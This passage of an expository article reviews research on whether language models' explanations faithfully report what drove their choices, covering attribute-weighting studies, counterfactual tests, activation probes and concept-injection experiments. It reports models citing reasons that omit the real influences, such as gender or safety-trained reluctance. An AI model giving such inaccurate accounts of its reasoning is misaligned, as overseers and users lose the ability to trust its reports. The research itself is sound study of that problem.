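*d**f* is the number of levels by which option A beats option B on attribute *f*, and is negative if B is better. The weight β*f* measures how much the attribute matters to the model, and β₀ allows for a general preference for whichever option is labelled A. Freedman and Toni then applied the formula to 100 new problems. They treated the attribute whose β*f* · *d**f* most favoured the predicted option as the one that drove the choice.

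In an example with invented weights, drug A is one level better than the other drug on efficacy (weight 1.2), two levels better on durability (0.5) and one level worse on safety (0.9). The drugs have the same adherence, and β₀ is zero. The contributions are 1.2, 1.0 and −0.9, which add up to 1.3, so the formula gives A a probability of 79%. Efficacy is the driver because its contribution is the largest. A model that replied "A. Durability." would count as wrong, though durability contributed almost as much.

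Across four families of models, each tested with and without reasoning, the formula predicted 80.4% of the new choices, but the attribute the model named matched the inferred driver only 61.0% of the time. Near ties between the two largest contributions explain many of the mismatches. When the comparison was based on the option the model chose, the mismatch rate was 42.0% in the quarter of cases where those contributions were closest and 11.0% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border, models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of replies, so they weren't naming attributes at random.

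Three of the four model families named the factor inferred to have driven their choices more often when they reasoned first, in all three subjects. GPT-5-nano's rate on the policy problems rose from 55% to 75%. The reasoning version of Ministral-3-14B did worse than the ordinary version, but its choices were also harder to predict, so the formula may have identified its reasons less accurately.

A mismatch doesn't prove that the model misreported its reason, because the formula describes how a model weighs attributes on average, and a particular choice could rest on something else. Freedman and Toni therefore took 314 mismatches and removed each attribute in turn. Removing the attribute inferred from the formula changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36.0%. Some of these choices would have changed anyway, since two replies to the same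 underlying problem agreed only 73% of the time in the main experiment. Still, the formula was a better guide than the model's stated reason to which attribute the choice depended on.

### Influential facts that explanations leave out

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) measured how each fact affected a model's answer by changing that fact. In the paper's opening example, GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials and cited age, skills and character. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, but its explanations never mentioned gender.

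For the main experiments, a second language model listed the facts in each question and rewrote the question to remove or replace one fact at a time. Matton and colleagues defined a fact's causal effect as

effect = average over the rewrites *x*′ of *D*ₖₗ( P(answer | *x*′) ‖ P(answer | *x*) ),

where *x* is the original question and *D*ₖₗ, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is zero if the rewrite leaves the probabilities of the answers unchanged and grows as they diverge. They compared this effect with the share of the model's explanations that implied the fact was influential. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation between the two measures across its facts, so it can range from −1 to 1.

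| Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed to reveal social bias | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Medical licensing exam | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Each score comes from only 30 questions, so the scores are too uncertain to rank the models with confidence. The individual cases are more informative. One medical question describes a young woman who collapses at cheerleading practice, arrives at hospital alert and oriented, and refuses treatment. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, at 0.32, but none of Claude's explanations mentioned it. Nearly all mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, whose effects were 0.07 and 0.10.

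Another question asks whether a rich man or a low-income man is "generally incompetent", given that one of them asked for help at a bake sale. The models almost always declined to choose, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o explained that the evidence was ambiguous. But when the question no longer mentioned wealth, these two models frequently picked the man who had asked for help, even though the evidence was still ambiguous and they still had a good reason to decline. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had made the models reluctant to choose between people described by their social identity. The explanations didn't mention this reluctance.

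GPT-3.5 still scored 0.72 on this question because it also cited what each man was doing, which did have a large effect. The correlation can therefore be high even when an explanation leaves out something important.

### Saying what would have changed the answer

The bookkeeper could ask, "What would the ledger have to show for you to answer 'paid once'?" The assistant's answer to this would be easier to check, because someone could change the ledger that way, start a new conversation and see whether the assistant answers "paid once".

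Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, ran this test on seven models with 7 to 70 billion weights. After a model answered, they asked it to revise the input so that its answer would change to one they specified. A Llama model correctly worked out that a parcel weighed 16 pounds, and they asked it to revise the problem so that it would answer 25. It changed one number, which made the correct answer 22. When they gave it the revised problem afresh, it answered 26.

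On arithmetic problems like this one, the revisions produced the requested answer at most 13% of the time. On film reviews, where the task was to reverse the verdict, six of the seven models succeeded at least 84% of the time. Neither result is strong evidence about self-knowledge. A model could fail the first task because it is bad at arithmetic, and almost any reader can turn a favourable review into a hostile one without knowing how a model reads reviews.

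*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tests self-knowledge more directly. The researchers used simple descriptions of people or houses with two to four features, and collected a model's answer for every possible combination of those features. In the income task, for example, the model judged from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. Because the researchers had all the answers, they knew the smallest change that would reverse any one of them.

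When asked only for a change that would reverse the answer, models usually gave one that worked but was much larger than necessary. The reasoning model o3 succeeded every time, but to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, it often gave the house the maximum floor area and the maximum number of floors, bedrooms and bathrooms. When models were asked for the smallest change that would work, their average success rate on the income task fell from 97% to 36%, because they mostly proposed changes that were too small. Random variation in the answers can't explain these failures, at least for the Llama model checked, because 91% of its failed changes still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question.

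If an assistant tells the bookkeeper that it would have answered "paid once" had the ledger been blank, it is probably right, but she doesn't learn which entries mattered. Saying that a different date on the second payment would have been enough to change its answer is more informative, but only if the claim is true. To find the smallest change that would alter its answer, a model has to predict its own answers to many similar cases, and people might not do well at that either.

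### What activations reveal and reports omit

Several experiments compare a model's reports with its internal states. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its answer was correct, then compared the probes' predictions with the model's own judgment when asked whether the answer was true. On trivia questions, the probe for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 0.85 and the model's own judgment scored 0.74, where guessing would score 0.5. On arithmetic, the scores were 0.92 and 0.60.

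The activations therefore contained information about errors that the model's own assessment didn't fully reflect. But the researchers trained the probes on answers marked right or wrong, and the model had no such training for its assessments, which may explain part of the difference. The probes also transferred poorly between tasks that require different skills, so they were not detecting one general signal of truth.

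A model may also fail to use information in its activations. Orgad and colleagues found cases in which the activations identified the correct answer but the model kept giving a wrong one. Models do seem to use their confidence, however, which Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked a model, usually Gemma 3 12B, which of two latitudes was correct for a city, and measured its confidence by the probabilities it gave the two options. Before asking for a final answer, they told it what another model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was. Agolli reports that initial confidence predicted whether the model would change its answer when the advice contradicted it. The model changed its answer readily if its confidence was below a fairly sharp threshold, and resisted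 changing it otherwise.

The model also changed its answer less often when it could see its first one. It did so in 13.1% of cases when that answer was visible and in 32.5% when the researchers had replaced it with "xx". So if an assistant can see its earlier answer of "paid twice", stands by it, and cites only the ledger when the bookkeeper asks why, it may be leaving out the influence of that earlier answer. Kumaran and colleagues did not test how the model would have explained itself, though.

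Later work that Agolli cites suggests that a model's internal confidence and its stated confidence can have different effects. In one experiment, internal representations of confidence drove models' decisions to abstain from answering. In another, models' stated confidence did not guide such decisions, even when the penalties for mistakes made abstaining the best choice.

### Concepts that researchers inject

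The studies discussed so far test a model's reports about influences that researchers had to infer or measure. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) created the influence himself. He recorded the pattern of activations associated with a concept, added it to the model's activations during a later conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. In control trials, he injected nothing.

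In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and identified it as related to text in capital letters. It reported the injection before it had written anything about capitals, so it wasn't inferring the concept from its own words. According to Agolli, the success rate was about 20% under the best conditions. Lindsey himself warns that details in these reports, such as Claude's description of the thought as "overly intense", may be embellishments prompted by the question.

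Lindsey also tested whether models disavow words they did not produce. He inserted an out-of-place word as the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models tended to call the word an accident, but some accepted it as intended more often when he also injected the matching concept into the activations for the text before the word. This suggests that they were using cached activations from earlier in the conversation as well as judging whether the word fitted. The result also means that an experimenter can give a model a false record of its own intentions.

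Researchers disagree about how much a model detects in the first kind of test. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models can detect that something unusual has happened in their processing, but not what it was. On this view, a model names the right concept only because the injection makes it more likely to talk about that concept. Wrong guesses are unrelated in meaning to the injected concept, and the most common is "apple". *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that smaller open models can also detect injections, but for one of them, Qwen-32B, success depended strongly on the wording of the prompt.

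Even detecting intrusions reliably wouldn't be enough for the bookkeeper. Her remark and the ledger are both ordinary text in the context, so neither should register as an intrusion. She needs the assistant to report which of them influenced it, and for that it has to identify the content of the influence.

### People who invent their reasons

Lederman and Mahowald compare their results to an influential account of human introspection that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977. In one of the experiments behind that account, shoppers said which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have affected their choice when the experimenters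 asked.

Psychologists call this *confabulation*, which is giving a false account of one's reasons without meaning to deceive. The shoppers seem to have done the same thing as an assistant that answers because of the remark but cites the ledger as its reason. This similarity is no reason to trust the assistant more. At most, it counts against the argument that a system can't have reasons if it misreports them, since people have reasons and sometimes misreport them.

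### A test for separate grounds

Suppose a second program with an excellent record reviews the assistant's work. It warns that conclusions like "paid twice" are usually badly reasoned, but doesn't identify a mistake. The assistant agrees that its conclusion isn't justified but keeps it anyway. Philosophers call holding a belief while judging it unjustified *epistemic akrasia*. The assistant may just be giving inconsistent replies to two different prompts. Agolli proposes a test of whether the conclusion and the assessment instead rest on different grounds. The test assumes that some internal signal, such as confidence, governs whether the assistant keeps its conclusion.

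| What the experimenter changes | What stays fixed | Does the assistant's decision to keep its conclusion change? | Does its self-assessment change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internal signal | The warning and the reviewer's record | Yes | No |
| The reviewer's record | The internal signal, at a strong level | No | Yes |

This pattern is a *double dissociation*, which neuropsychologists have long used as evidence that two abilities depend on separate mechanisms. The second row is needed because the first could also occur if the self-assessment hardly responds to anything. Researchers can already strengthen or suppress internal patterns, as Lindsey did, so the experiment looks feasible.

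A double dissociation wouldn't settle whether the assistant should keep its conclusion. In one of Agolli's cases, an agent concludes that a firm has paid the same bill twice because one identifier appears on two lines of the ledger. But identifiers can repeat in that ledger, and the agent has no other evidence. Its self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, and the agent should drop it. Agolli argues that an agent can sometimes do better by overriding its self-assessment, but this requires an internal signal that tracks whether its *reasoning* was sound, which he says "no study has yet measured". Orgad's probes and Kumaran's confidence scores concern whether an *answer* is correct. The agent with the repeated identifier might be right by luck, while an agent that reasons well from a ledger with a clerical error will be wrong. Agolli proposes testing models on both kinds of case to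 tell the two signals apart.

He also gives an invented example to show why a self-assessment that is usually right can still be a poor reason to drop a conclusion. An agent receives warnings about 1,000 conclusions, 900 of them badly reasoned, and its self-assessment is correct for 920 of the 1,000. The agent has a good internal signal, so it has already dropped most of the bad conclusions. Of those it keeps, it assesses 101 as badly reasoned, but 57 of these are well reasoned. It assesses the other 39 as well reasoned, and only one of these is badly reasoned.

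In this example, the self-assessment still helps in deciding what to check, because 44 of the 101 disputed conclusions are bad. If the bookkeeper's assistant keeps its answer of "paid twice" but reports that it can't justify it, the bookkeeper should check the ledger before asking the supplier for a refund.
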